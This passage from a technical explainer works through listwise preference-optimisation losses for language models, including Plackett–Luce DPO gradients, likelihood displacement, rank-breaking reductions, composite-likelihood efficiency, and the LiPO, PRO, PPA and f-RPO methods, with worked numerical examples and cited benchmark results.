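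Once the log-probabilities are known, the loss takes little compute, since each denominator is a running total from the bottom of the list. Most of the compute goes to running the network on all $n$ outputs. The method works for any policy that assigns probabilities to outputs, and *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses it to train models on ranked chains of video captions. For data that rank only the best $k$ outputs, Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, stop the sum after $k$ choices.

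### The loss at the start of training

Before the first update, every implicit reward is zero, so every strength is 1. Each choice is then uniform over the remaining outputs, and the order has probability

$$\frac{1}{n} \times \frac{1}{n-1} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{n!}.$$

The loss therefore starts at $\log n!$, which is 0.69 for two outputs, 1.79 for three and 3.18 for four. As with pairs, this starting value doesn't depend on how well the reference model ranks the list.

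Comparing the loss with its starting value helps in reading training curves, because the same loss means different things at different list lengths. A loss of 0.965 is a clear improvement for a triple, which starts at 1.79, but for a pair, which starts at 0.69, it would mean that training had moved the implicit rewards in the wrong direction. Averaging the loss over the choices in each list doesn't fully remove the effect of length, since this average starts at 0.69 for a pair but 1.06 for a list of four. If a dataset contains lists of very different lengths, the long ones also dominate the average loss over the dataset, because a list of nine starts at 12.8, more than 18 times the value for a pair.

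### The gradient for each rank

Each choice in the sequence works like a small classification problem, in which the policy should pick the output that the rater picked. The derivative of its loss with respect to an implicit reward is the model's probability of picking that output, minus 1 if the rater did pick it. Let

$$p_k^{(m)} = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{j=m}^{n} e^{g_j}}$$

be the probability of picking $y_k$ at stage $m$. Output $y_k$ is available at stages 1 to $k$ and wins at stage $k$. Adding up the stages gives

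$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_k} = \sum_{m=1}^{k} p_k^{(m)} - 1 \quad (k < n), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_n} = \sum_{m=1}^{n-1} p_n^{(m)}.$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a negative value raises the implicit reward and a positive value lowers it.

At the start of training with four outputs, the probabilities are 1/4 at the first choice, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third:

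| Output | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −3/4 | | | −3/4 |
| Second | +1/4 | −2/3 | | −5/12 |
| Third | +1/4 | +1/3 | −1/2 | +1/12 |
| Worst | +1/4 | +1/3 | +1/2 | +13/12 |

The first update pushes the best two outputs up and the worst one down hard. It also pushes the third output down slightly, because that output's win over the worst doesn't quite offset its defeats by the best two.

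With nine outputs, the first update raises the top six and lowers the bottom three. The derivative is −0.89 for the best output, almost zero (−0.004) for the sixth, and +1.83 for the worst. In very long lists, the boundary between raised and lowered outputs lies about 63% of the way down.

The derivatives change as the policy learns. For the ranking A, B, C, they start at −2/3, −1/6 and +5/6. When the strengths reach 4, 2 and 1, they are −3/7, −1/21 and +10/21. B's derivative is then close to zero, so further updates mostly widen the gap between A and C.

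The update to a middle output can also change direction. Suppose the policy overrates B, with strengths of 2 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. The derivatives become −0.71, +0.37 and +0.34, so the update lowers B slightly more than C, although the data rank B above C. This happens because the first-place term, which favours A over B, outweighs the second-place term, which favours B over C.

*Modelling Time-Varying Rankings with Autoregressive and Score-Driven Dynamics* (2021), which applies Plackett–Luce to ice hockey results, includes bounds on these derivatives. In terms of the loss, the derivative for the output at rank $k$ lies between −1 and $k-1$, and for the worst output it lies between 0 and $n-1$. The gradient from one list can therefore push any output up by at most 1, but can push the worst one down by close to $n-1$. This happens when the policy strongly favours the output that the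 rater put last, because the model then gives that output a high probability at every choice, and the rater chose a different one each time. The downward push can approach 8 in a list of nine but cannot exceed 1 in a pair.

Because of this asymmetry, a rater who mistakenly puts an excellent output at the bottom of a long list can cause a much larger update than one who makes the same mistake in a pair. The bound follows from the formula, but how much such mistakes harm a trained model depends on how often they occur and on safeguards such as gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update.

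### All the listed outputs can lose probability

The loss depends only on differences between the implicit rewards. Adding the same constant to all of them therefore leaves it unchanged, and its derivatives with respect to the rewards in a list always sum to zero. Minimising the loss separates the rewards of the outputs but need not make any of the outputs likely under the policy.

Here are two invented policies with $\beta = 0.1$, trained on the ranking A, B, C. The numbers are changes in log-probability relative to the reference model:

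| | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | +10.00 | +3.07 | −3.86 | 0.965 |
| Policy 2 | −2.00 | −8.93 | −15.86 | 0.965 |

Both policies have strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so their losses are identical. But the second policy has made even the best output 86% less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to texts outside the list, which no rater has judged. Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it only compares the listed outputs with each other.

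The pairwise loss has the same blind spot, and its effect is well documented. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports sharp drops on test data in the likelihood of both preferred and rejected outputs after DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred output's probability "likelihood displacement" and reproduced it even with one prompt and single-token outputs. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell during training from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, on average over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

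It can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to similarity between outputs. All outputs share the network's parameters, so lowering one output's probability tends to lower the probability of others that the network represents in a similar way. They measure this with a score computed from hidden embeddings, the network's internal representations of a text. They sum the embeddings over each output's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred output's sum. A high score means that lowering the rejected output's probability is likely to lower the preferred output's too. Removing the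 highest-scoring pairs from the data prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term that rewards a high probability for the preferred output.

Those experiments used pairs, but a first-order calculation shows how the mechanism carries over to lists. After a small gradient step, the change in an output's log-probability is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k \,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x) \big\rangle, \qquad c_k = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_k}.$$

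At the start of training, the coefficients for a pair are 1/2 and −1/2. If the two gradients have equal length, the winner's probability cannot fall, because the inner product of its gradient with itself is at least as large as the inner product of its gradient with the loser's.

A list of four has no such protection. The best output has a coefficient of 3/4 and the worst −13/12. Suppose their gradients are equal in length and nearly parallel, while the gradients of the two middle outputs are orthogonal to both. The best output's log-probability then changes in proportion to 3/4 − 13/12 = −1/3, so it falls on the first step. This requires an unusual list, in which the network represents the best and worst outputs almost identically. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in one line and be ranked first and last.

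### Convexity and unlimited gaps

The loss on a list is convex in the implicit rewards because it is a sum of linear terms, $-g_k$, and convex terms of the form $\log \sum_j e^{g_j}$. Whether it is also convex in the policy's parameters depends on the policy.

Wu and colleagues prove that it is for log-linear policies. Such a policy describes each output by a fixed vector of features $\psi(x,y)$ and assigns it a probability proportional to $e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y)}$. If the reference model has the same form, then $g$ is linear in $\theta$ apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels. For a single list, the matrix of second derivatives is

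$$\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta^2 \sum_{m=1}^{n-1} \mathrm{Cov}_{p^{(m)}}\big[\psi(x,y)\big],$$

where each covariance is over the outputs remaining at stage $m$, weighted by their probabilities of being picked. A covariance matrix never has negative curvature, so neither does the sum, and any local minimum is a global one. Real language models learn their features as they train, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. It also requires fixed lists. When the policy generates its own lists during training, the objective is no longer convex in general, even for log-linear policies, and Wu and colleagues prove only weaker guarantees.

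A longer list adds information because each choice contributes its own covariance to the sum. Wu and colleagues conclude that a list is more informative than any single pair drawn from it, but this result does not cover the comparison with all the list's pairs taken together.

Convexity doesn't guarantee that a minimum exists. Turner and colleagues explain that a Plackett–Luce model has finite best-fitting strengths only if the wins and losses form a strongly connected network, in which a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A single ranking of each list never meets this condition, because the worst output beats nothing. If the policy can move the implicit rewards freely, widening the gaps between them always reduces the loss. In the running example, doubling the gaps changes the strengths from 4, 2 and 1 to 16, 4 and 1, and the loss falls from 0.965 to 0.495. Doubling them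 again reduces the loss to 0.125.

For ordinary ranking data, Turner and colleagues solve this by adding artificial comparisons with a hypothetical item, which pull all the strengths towards each other. In language-model training, the shared parameters and the limited number of updates usually stop the gaps from growing without limit. Wu and colleagues rule this out in their theory by keeping $\theta$ within a fixed distance of the origin.

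Not every loss described as listwise has this property. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, use one that requires a numerical label for each output. They scale the labels to sum to 1, call the results $\bar z_i$, and minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar z_i \log \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{g_j}}.$$

This loss uses only the probabilities of the first choice, and it reaches its minimum when those probabilities equal the scaled labels. If the labels are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, a policy with strengths 4, 2 and 1 is already optimal, so the gradient is zero. Under the Plackett–Luce loss, training would continue to raise the strength of A and lower that of C.

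These losses are hard to tell apart by name. Ren and colleagues attribute their formula to LiPO (listwise preference optimisation), but *Follow the Winners* describes LiPO's loss as weighting each pair by its contribution to a ranking metric.

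## Splitting a ranking into pairs and weighting positions

The Plackett–Luce loss treats a ranking as one observation. The common alternative is to split the ranking into pairs, which statisticians call rank breaking, and apply the ordinary DPO loss to each pair. This needs no new loss function, but developers have to choose which pairs to keep and how much weight to give each one. Some natural choices give wrong estimates of the outputs' strengths even with unlimited data.

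### Which pairs to keep

Number the outputs from best to worst, let $g_i$ be the implicit reward of $y_i$, and write $\ell_{ij} = -\log\sigma(g_i - g_j)$ for the DPO loss on the pair in which $y_i$ beats $y_j$. Four reductions are in use or look tempting:

| Reduction | Loss on one list | Pairs from 4 outputs | Pairs from 9 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | $\sum_{i<j} \ell_{ij}$ | 6 | 36 |
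| Best against each other output | $\sum_{j>1} \ell_{1j}$ | 3 | 8 |
| Adjacent pairs | $\sum_{i<n} \ell_{i,i+1}$ | 3 | 8 |
| Best against worst | $\ell_{1n}$ | 1 | 1 |

Using all pairs keeps the whole order and discards only the fact that the pairs came from one ranking. Pairing the best output with each of the others keeps the winner but discards the order of the rest, so the rankings A, B, C, D and A, D, C, B yield the same three pairs. Using only adjacent pairs determines the full order with just $n-1$ pairs, but leaves out the comparisons between outputs far apart in the ranking. Pairing only the best with the worst, as Meng and colleagues did with their lists of five, ignores every output in the middle.

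The first update already differs between them. All implicit rewards start at zero, so each pair contributes $-1/2$ to the derivative for its winner and $+1/2$ to the derivative for its loser. For a list of four, with the Plackett–Luce loss for comparison (a negative derivative means that the update raises the implicit reward):

| Loss | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −3/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | +3/2 |
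| Best against each other output | −3/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| Adjacent pairs | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Best against worst | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Plackett–Luce | −3/4 | −5/12 | +1/12 | +13/12 |

At the start of training, comparing only adjacent outputs gives the same update as comparing only the best with the worst, because each middle output wins one adjacent pair and loses one, so these effects cancel. Comparing the best output with each of the others pushes the second-best down as hard as the worst. Using all pairs treats the top and bottom of the ranking symmetrically. With nine outputs, it raises the top four, lowers the bottom four and leaves the fifth unchanged, whereas Plackett–Luce raises the top six.

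*MPPO* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes another variant, which adds up the score differences before applying the logistic function. With implicit rewards as the scores, the merged loss for comparing the best output with all the others is $-\log\sigma\big(\sum_{j>1}(g_1 - g_j)\big)$. (MPPO itself uses each output's geometric-mean probability per token as the score.) A wide margin on one pair can then offset a mistake on another. For example, if the implicit rewards in ranked order are 1, 2 and −2, the best output scores below the second, but the merged loss is only 0.13, compared with 1.36 when the two pair losses are computed separately and added.

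### Why InstructGPT kept a list's pairs together

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model on all the pairs from each list of four to nine outputs, keeping pairs from the same list in the same batch. They had first tried shuffling the pairs into one large dataset, but the model overfitted within a single pass. In a list of nine, every output belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling spreads it over eight separate updates, which resembles training on the same text eight times.

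Keeping the pairs together also saves compute, because the network runs once on each output instead of once for every pair that contains it. The pair losses are then simple arithmetic on the scores. Ouyang and colleagues also averaged the loss over a list's pairs, so a list of nine didn't count six times as much as a list of four. DPO can save compute the same way, but the gradient then has to pass through all nine outputs at once, which takes more memory.

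Xie and colleagues incorrectly describe OpenAI's method as drawing one random pair from each list. Sampling one pair would give the same average gradient as the mean over all pairs, but with more noise.

### All pairs as a composite likelihood

If rankings follow Plackett–Luce, the all-pairs loss uses the correct probability for each pair taken alone, but it multiplies these probabilities as if the pairs were independent. Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood.

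With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the products of the pairwise probabilities for the six possible orders add up to only 0.82. The other 0.18 is the probability of two cycles, one in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and one with all three results reversed. No ranking can contain a cycle, so the composite likelihood assigns almost a fifth of its probability to impossible outcomes.

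Minimising the all-pairs loss still recovers the true strengths. Averaged over many rankings, the loss on the pair A and B is lowest when the model's probability that A beats B equals the true probability. The true strengths achieve this for every pair, so no other strengths can give a lower total loss. This holds as long as the true strengths give the correct probability for each pair, even if the pairs are not independent.

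The cost is in precision. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed it for a reward that is linear in known, fixed features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. They assume $N$ lists of $n$ outputs, with rankings that follow Plackett–Luce. For the all-pairs estimate $\hat\theta$ they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

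$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ shrinks as the possible range of rewards grows. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the outer products of feature differences over all pairs, so the bound covers errors only in directions in which the listed outputs actually differed. (When $\Sigma$ isn't invertible, the theorem adds a small regularisation term.)

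The full Plackett–Luce estimate has a similar bound, which also falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ but carries an additional factor of $n^2$. Taken literally, that would favour all pairs. Zhu and colleagues attribute the factor to a loose proof, and their comparison of variances points the other way. For large $N$, the errors of both estimates, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, approach normal distributions with variances

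$$\mathcal{I}^{-1} \ \text{(full likelihood)}, \qquad C_2^{-1} J\, C_2^{-1} \ \text{(all pairs)}.$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information of one ranking, $C_2$ is the average curvature of the all-pairs loss, and $J$ is the covariance of that loss's gradient. Pairs from one ranking are correlated, so the second formula doesn't reduce to $C_2^{-1}$, as it would if the pairs were independent and $J$ equalled $C_2$. By a classical theorem, the full-likelihood estimator has the smaller variance of the two.

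How much smaller is easy to compute when all the true rewards are equal. In the all-pairs gradient, an output's entry is then the number of outputs it beat, minus the average, and this number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $n-1$. Working through the formulas gives all pairs the following share of the full likelihood's information:

$$\frac{3n}{4(n+1)} \cdot \frac{n-1}{n - h_n}, \qquad h_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n.$$

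The same calculation for best against each other output gives $(n-1)/\big(n(n-h_n)\big)$.

| Outputs per list | All pairs | Best against each other output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 96% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 39% |
| 9 | 88% | 14% |

Using all pairs takes about 7% more lists than the full likelihood to reach the same precision when lists have four outputs, and about 14% more when they have nine. For very long lists, its efficiency relative to the full likelihood approaches 75%, which means about a third more lists. Unequal rewards change these figures, but the loss from ignoring the dependence between pairs looks modest at the list lengths people use. Discarding the order of the losers loses far more precision.

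Simulations by Zhu and colleagues also favoured the full likelihood over the pairwise estimator. They drew three-dimensional features and parameters at random and fitted both estimators to between 10 and 500 rankings. Both converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and the gap was wider for lists of nine than for lists of four.

A precise estimate doesn't guarantee a good policy, however. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible outputs in which the policy that picks the output with the highest estimated reward stays at least 0.1 below the optimum on average, however many comparisons there are. The data rarely include one of the outputs, so its estimated reward can be far too high. They note that the same failure occurs with longer rankings. They propose penalising outputs that the data cover poorly, and they see the usual penalty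 for deviating from the reference model as a rough version of this.

### Adjacent pairs and other misleading reductions

The argument for all pairs does not hold when the ranking itself determines which pairs to keep, as when only adjacent pairs are kept. With the same strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A stands directly before B in the orders A, B, C and C, A, B, which have probabilities of 0.381 and 0.095. B stands directly before A in B, A, C and C, B, A, which have probabilities of 0.229 and 0.048. A is therefore directly before B 1.72 times as often as B is directly before A (0.476 to 0.276), although A is twice as strong as B.

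The distortion arises because an adjacent pair records a win only if the loser is ranked immediately below the winner. B is second with probability 2/3 when A is first, while A is second with probability 4/5 when B is first. The data therefore include a larger share of B's wins over A than of A's wins over B.

Best against worst has the opposite bias:

| Pair | True ratio of strengths | Ratio of wins, adjacent pairs | Ratio of wins, best against worst |
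|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1.72 | 3.33 |
| B and C | 2 | 1.84 | 2.40 |
| A and C | 4 | 2.75 | 8.00 |

Fitting Bradley–Terry to unlimited adjacent pairs would give strengths of about 2.92, 1.76 and 1, while fitting it to best-against-worst pairs would give 8, 2.4 and 1. Both keep the right order here, but the gaps between strengths determine how far the policy moves from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over C by the ratio of their strengths to the tenth power. This factor is about a million for the true strengths, 45,000 for the adjacent fit and a billion for the best-against-worst fit.

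Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that adjacent pairs recover the right strengths only when all the strengths are equal. Their estimator solves moment equations built from the pair counts instead of minimising a loss, but the error comes from the counts in either case. In their tests on rankings simulated from Plackett–Luce, all pairs recovered the strengths about as well as the full likelihood, and adjacent pairs did worse than both. On a dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi, the adjacent-pair estimate didn't converge to the reference values. Because those values came from a full-likelihood fit to all 5,000 rankings, the sushi test can't fairly compare the full likelihood with all pairs.

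Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, state the general rule for the likelihood version. A reduction that compares a position with any lower position must compare it with every lower position and give those comparisons equal weight. Comparing all pairs satisfies the rule, as does comparing the best output with each of the others. Comparing only adjacent pairs, or only the best output with the worst, breaks it for lists of three or more. Comparing every output with the worst one also breaks it, and would put A's wins over B at 2.73 times B's wins over A. The rule treats the top and bottom of a list differently because Plackett–Luce builds rankings from the top.

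The rule holds because, if A and B are both still available at the $i$-th choice, the rater's chances of picking A and picking B are in the ratio of their strengths, whatever has already been removed. A reduction preserves this ratio as long as it counts the win regardless of where the loser ends up.

The rule leaves one freedom, which is a separate weight $w_i$ for each upper position:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} w_i \sum_{j>i} -\log\sigma(g_i - g_j).$$

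Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, recommend this family for Plackett–Luce data. Setting every weight to 1 gives all pairs, and setting all but $w_1$ to zero keeps only the pairs that compare the best output with each of the others. The weights $w_i = 2/(n-i+1)$, which are 1/2, 2/3 and 1 for four outputs, make the first update identical to that of the Plackett–Luce loss. They also remove the loss of precision when the true rewards are equal. The first choice produces $n-1$ pairs and the last only one, so unweighted all pairs gives the early choices too much influence, and these weights correct for that. Zhao and Xia illustrate their family with weights of 1/3 and 1/2 for three items, which is the same scheme apart from a factor of two.

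These results assume that the rankings are random draws from a Plackett–Luce model, as they might be with many human raters. A deterministic reward model gives the same order every time, so there are no finite strengths to recover or distort. The reductions then differ only in which outputs they train on and how strongly.

### LiPO and its ranking-metric weights

Some losses don't try to recover strengths at all. They aim for a good order, with most of the attention on the top of the list. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, took one of them from search-engine ranking, where it goes by the name LambdaLoss. It is the all-pairs loss with a weight on each pair:

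$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1 + e^{-(g_i - g_j)}\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+t_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+t_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $t_i$ is output $i$'s current rank under the policy's implicit rewards. (The base of the logarithm only rescales the loss.) The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is the amount by which DCG, the discounted gain that NDCG normalises, would change if the two outputs swapped places, so the training target is a high DCG.

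Suppose A, B and C have labels of 0.66, 0.50 and 0.34. When the policy ranks them correctly, the weights are 0.061 for A and B, 0.157 for A and C, and 0.019 for B and C. If the policy instead puts C first, A second and B third, the weight on B and C nearly quadruples to 0.074 because the worst output now holds the top place. The weight on A and B falls to 0.022. At the first step, all the implicit rewards are zero, so the places and the weights depend on how the code breaks ties.

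Liu and colleagues wanted a loss that takes the labels into account. Plackett–Luce and plain all pairs treat a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Under LambdaLoss, the best–worst pair of the first list weighs about 50 times as much as that of the second, when both are in the right order. This seems sensible if the labels are reliable, and near-ties then have little effect. But it also makes the loss depend on the scale of the judge's scores, not only their order.

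The experiments used T5 models, which were already old by 2024. Liu and colleagues sampled eight outputs per prompt from a 770-million-parameter policy, compared all of them with an 11-billion-parameter reward model, and used each output's average win probability as its label. They then measured how often the trained policy's outputs beat the reference text of the dataset:

| Loss | Reddit summaries, reward model | Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 | HH dialogue, reward model | HH dialogue, PaLM 2 |
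|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The reward-model columns are less reliable, because the same model labelled the training data and picked the checkpoints. With PaLM 2, an independent language model, as the judge, the gain on summaries is about one point, which is within the reported uncertainty. The gain on dialogue is clearer, at three points. LambdaLoss had its largest lead with human raters, who chose the best of three outputs. On summaries they chose it 40% of the time, against 19% for all pairs and 16% for Plackett–Luce. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The rest were ties. When Liu and colleagues replaced either part of the weight with a constant, the results got worse, so both the labels and the positions seem to contribute.

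In these experiments, the softmax loss that Ren and colleagues attribute to LiPO is only a baseline. It scored 75.4% on summaries according to the reward model, much worse than LambdaLoss. Liu and colleagues explain that it suits data in which most labels are zero, such as clicks on search results. Sampled outputs rarely have labels like these.

### PRO

PRO, short for preference ranking optimisation, keeps the Plackett–Luce formula and changes the score. It uses the average log-probability per token under the policy, with no reference model:

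$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{1}{|y_k|}\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

This loss is combined with a supervised term that raises the probability of the best output. The full method also multiplies the scores by the gaps between the outputs' reward-model scores, which strengthens the push against outputs that are much worse than the current pick. The basic formula targets the likelihood of the ranking under length-normalised probabilities, so the loss compares the same quantities as length-normalised ranking accuracy.

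Liu and colleagues classify PRO and the Plackett–Luce form of DPO as the same loss, but Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) point out in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* that the two have different reward functions. In LiPO's results, "PRO" labels a model trained on implicit rewards, so those results are weak evidence of how PRO performs in its original form.

### Training on a smoothed NDCG

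LambdaLoss improves DCG indirectly, through weights. Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA), which Zhao and colleagues first published as Ordinal Preference Optimization, uses NDCG itself as the loss. This is difficult because NDCG changes only when two outputs swap places. Between swaps its gradient is zero, so it can't guide training.

PPA gets around this by replacing the sorted order with a table of soft assignments. Let $\mathbf g$ be the vector of implicit rewards and $\mathbf a$ the vector whose $j$-th entry is $\sum_m |g_j - g_m|$. Row $i$ of the table describes which output occupies place $i$:

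$$\hat P_{i} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(n+1-2i)\,\mathbf g - \mathbf a}{\tau}\right).$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, each row puts all its weight on a single output and the table becomes an exact sort. For the strengths 4, 2 and 1, with $\tau = 1$, it is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Second place | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Third place | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
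| Column total | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.93 |

Each row adds up to 1, but the columns don't, so B would count 1.14 times and A only 0.93 times. PPA therefore rescales rows and columns in turn until both add up to 1, a procedure called Sinkhorn scaling. With the rescaled table $\tilde P$, the loss on one list is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPA}} = -\frac{1}{\max \mathrm{DCG}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_j \tilde P_{ij}\,(2^{\psi_j} - 1)}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

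Zhao and colleagues also test a simpler approximation, ApproxNDCG, which smooths the places instead of the sorting. It estimates the place of output $j$ as

$$\hat t_j = 1 + \sum_{i \ne j} \sigma\big(\alpha (g_i - g_j)\big).$$

If $\alpha = 1$, this is the output's expected place under Plackett–Luce, which is 1.53 for A, 2.00 for B and 2.47 for C. Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 25, which brings the estimates very close to 1, 2 and 3.

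Exact NDCG reaches its maximum once the implicit rewards put the outputs in the right order, so unlike Plackett–Luce or all-pairs losses, it gives no incentive to keep widening the gaps between those rewards. Because the order is based on implicit rewards, a perfect NDCG doesn't ensure that the policy gives the best output the highest probability.

For their experiments, Zhao and colleagues built lists of eight outputs by combining UltraFeedback outputs with samples from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, all scored by the reward model ArmoRM. They kept the two best, the two worst and four random others. The figures below are win rates of trained Qwen2-0.5B models against the supervised fine-tuned model they started from:

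| Loss | Preference model | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 63.8% | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Plackett–Luce | 63.0% | 57.1% | 53.1% |
| LambdaLoss | 62.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| PPA | 64.3% | 61.6% | 53.4% |

PPA led on AlpacaEval but not on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, its AlpacaEval lead over LambdaLoss shrank to about one point, 61.3% against 60.4%. Human raters preferred PPA to DPO in 55% of comparisons and to LiPO in 54%. They judged 300 pairs across three match-ups. At about 100 pairs per match-up, the standard error is roughly five points, so neither result differs clearly from an even split.

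NDCG also probably doesn't explain why PPA worked. Lowering the temperature brings the loss closer to true NDCG, but it tended to make the trained model worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing an order on several good outputs with similar labels may reduce the probability of some of them, and that the sharper loss has flat stretches where training stalls. Replacing the gain $2^{\psi}-1$ with the plain label made little difference. Leaving out the Sinkhorn scaling lowered the result on the preference model by seven points, more than any difference between the losses in the table.

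### The rank weights of f-RPO

*f*-RPO, which Haldar and colleagues introduced in October 2026, replaces comparisons between outputs with a comparison between two distributions. One contains outputs in the role of the preferred output, and the other contains outputs in the role of a worse alternative. To draw from them, pick a rank $i$ with probability $\rho_i$ and take the output there as preferred. Then pick a lower rank $j$ with probability $q_{j \mid i}$ and take that output as the alternative. Haldar and colleagues choose

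$$\rho_i \propto n - i, \qquad q_{j\mid i} \propto j - i,$$

so high ranks serve as the preferred output more often, and distant ranks serve more often as the alternative. The general loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \rho_i \Big[ T(g_i) - \sum_{j>i} q_{j \mid i}\, f^*\big(T(g_j)\big) \Big].$$

The convex function $f$ defines an *f*-divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$, and $T$ is an increasing function that maps the implicit reward into the domain of $f^*$. The minimum loss is the negative of the divergence between the two distributions, so training fits the implicit reward to distinguish them as well as possible.

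Adding up the weights shows how often each rank of a four-output list plays each role. Call the two columns $b_i$ and $a_i$:

| | Preferred, $b_i$ | Alternative, $a_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.64 |

Haldar and colleagues favour two divergences. For one list, their losses simplify to

$$\text{reverse KL: } \sum_i \big( b_i e^{-g_i} + a_i g_i \big), \qquad \text{total variation: } \tfrac12 \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,\sigma(g_i).$$

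The first reverse-KL update has derivatives of −0.50, −0.25, +0.11 and +0.64, in roughly the same proportions as Plackett–Luce. The two losses differ more later in training. The reverse-KL loss for a single output is lowest where $e^{g} = b/a$, so an output that always came second would settle at a strength of 4, and one that always came third at 0.6. An output that always came last would keep being pushed down at a constant rate, because its term is linear in $g$. The total variation gradient shrinks both for outputs that the policy already ranks well and for those it ranks very wrongly, because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends. This should limit the damage from a mislabelled output.

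The total variation loss has a coarser target than its weights suggest. With unlimited data, it is lowest when the implicit reward is as high as possible for every output that appears more often as preferred than as rejected, and as low as possible for every other output. Separating two outputs in the same group does not lower the loss further. This is consistent with the order theorem of Haldar and colleagues, which rules out reversals at the optimum but allows ties. Any finer order has to come from the training process, which pushes higher ranks more strongly.

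Both losses depend on each implicit reward separately instead of on differences, so adding the same amount to every reward changes the loss. This does not always prevent all the listed outputs from losing probability together. In the example of two invented policies with strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the second policy makes even the best output less likely than before training. Total variation gives the first policy the lower loss (−0.118 against −0.100), but reverse KL gives the second policy the lower loss (0.196 against 0.258).

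## Which pairwise results hold for longer rankings

Chen and colleagues explain the low ranking accuracy of preference-tuned models with a few theorems about single pairs. Some describe the policy that DPO would reach with perfect data and perfect optimisation. Others concern what a low loss implies about the order of the two outputs. This second group relies on the fact that the loss of a pair depends on one number, the gap between two implicit rewards. The loss of a list of $n$ outputs depends on $n-1$ gaps, so for longer lists the loss value alone doesn't determine every gap.

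Chen and colleagues prove their theorems for pairs only. The list versions below are short derivations from the Plackett–Luce loss, except for the theorem on *f*-RPO, which comes from Haldar and colleagues.

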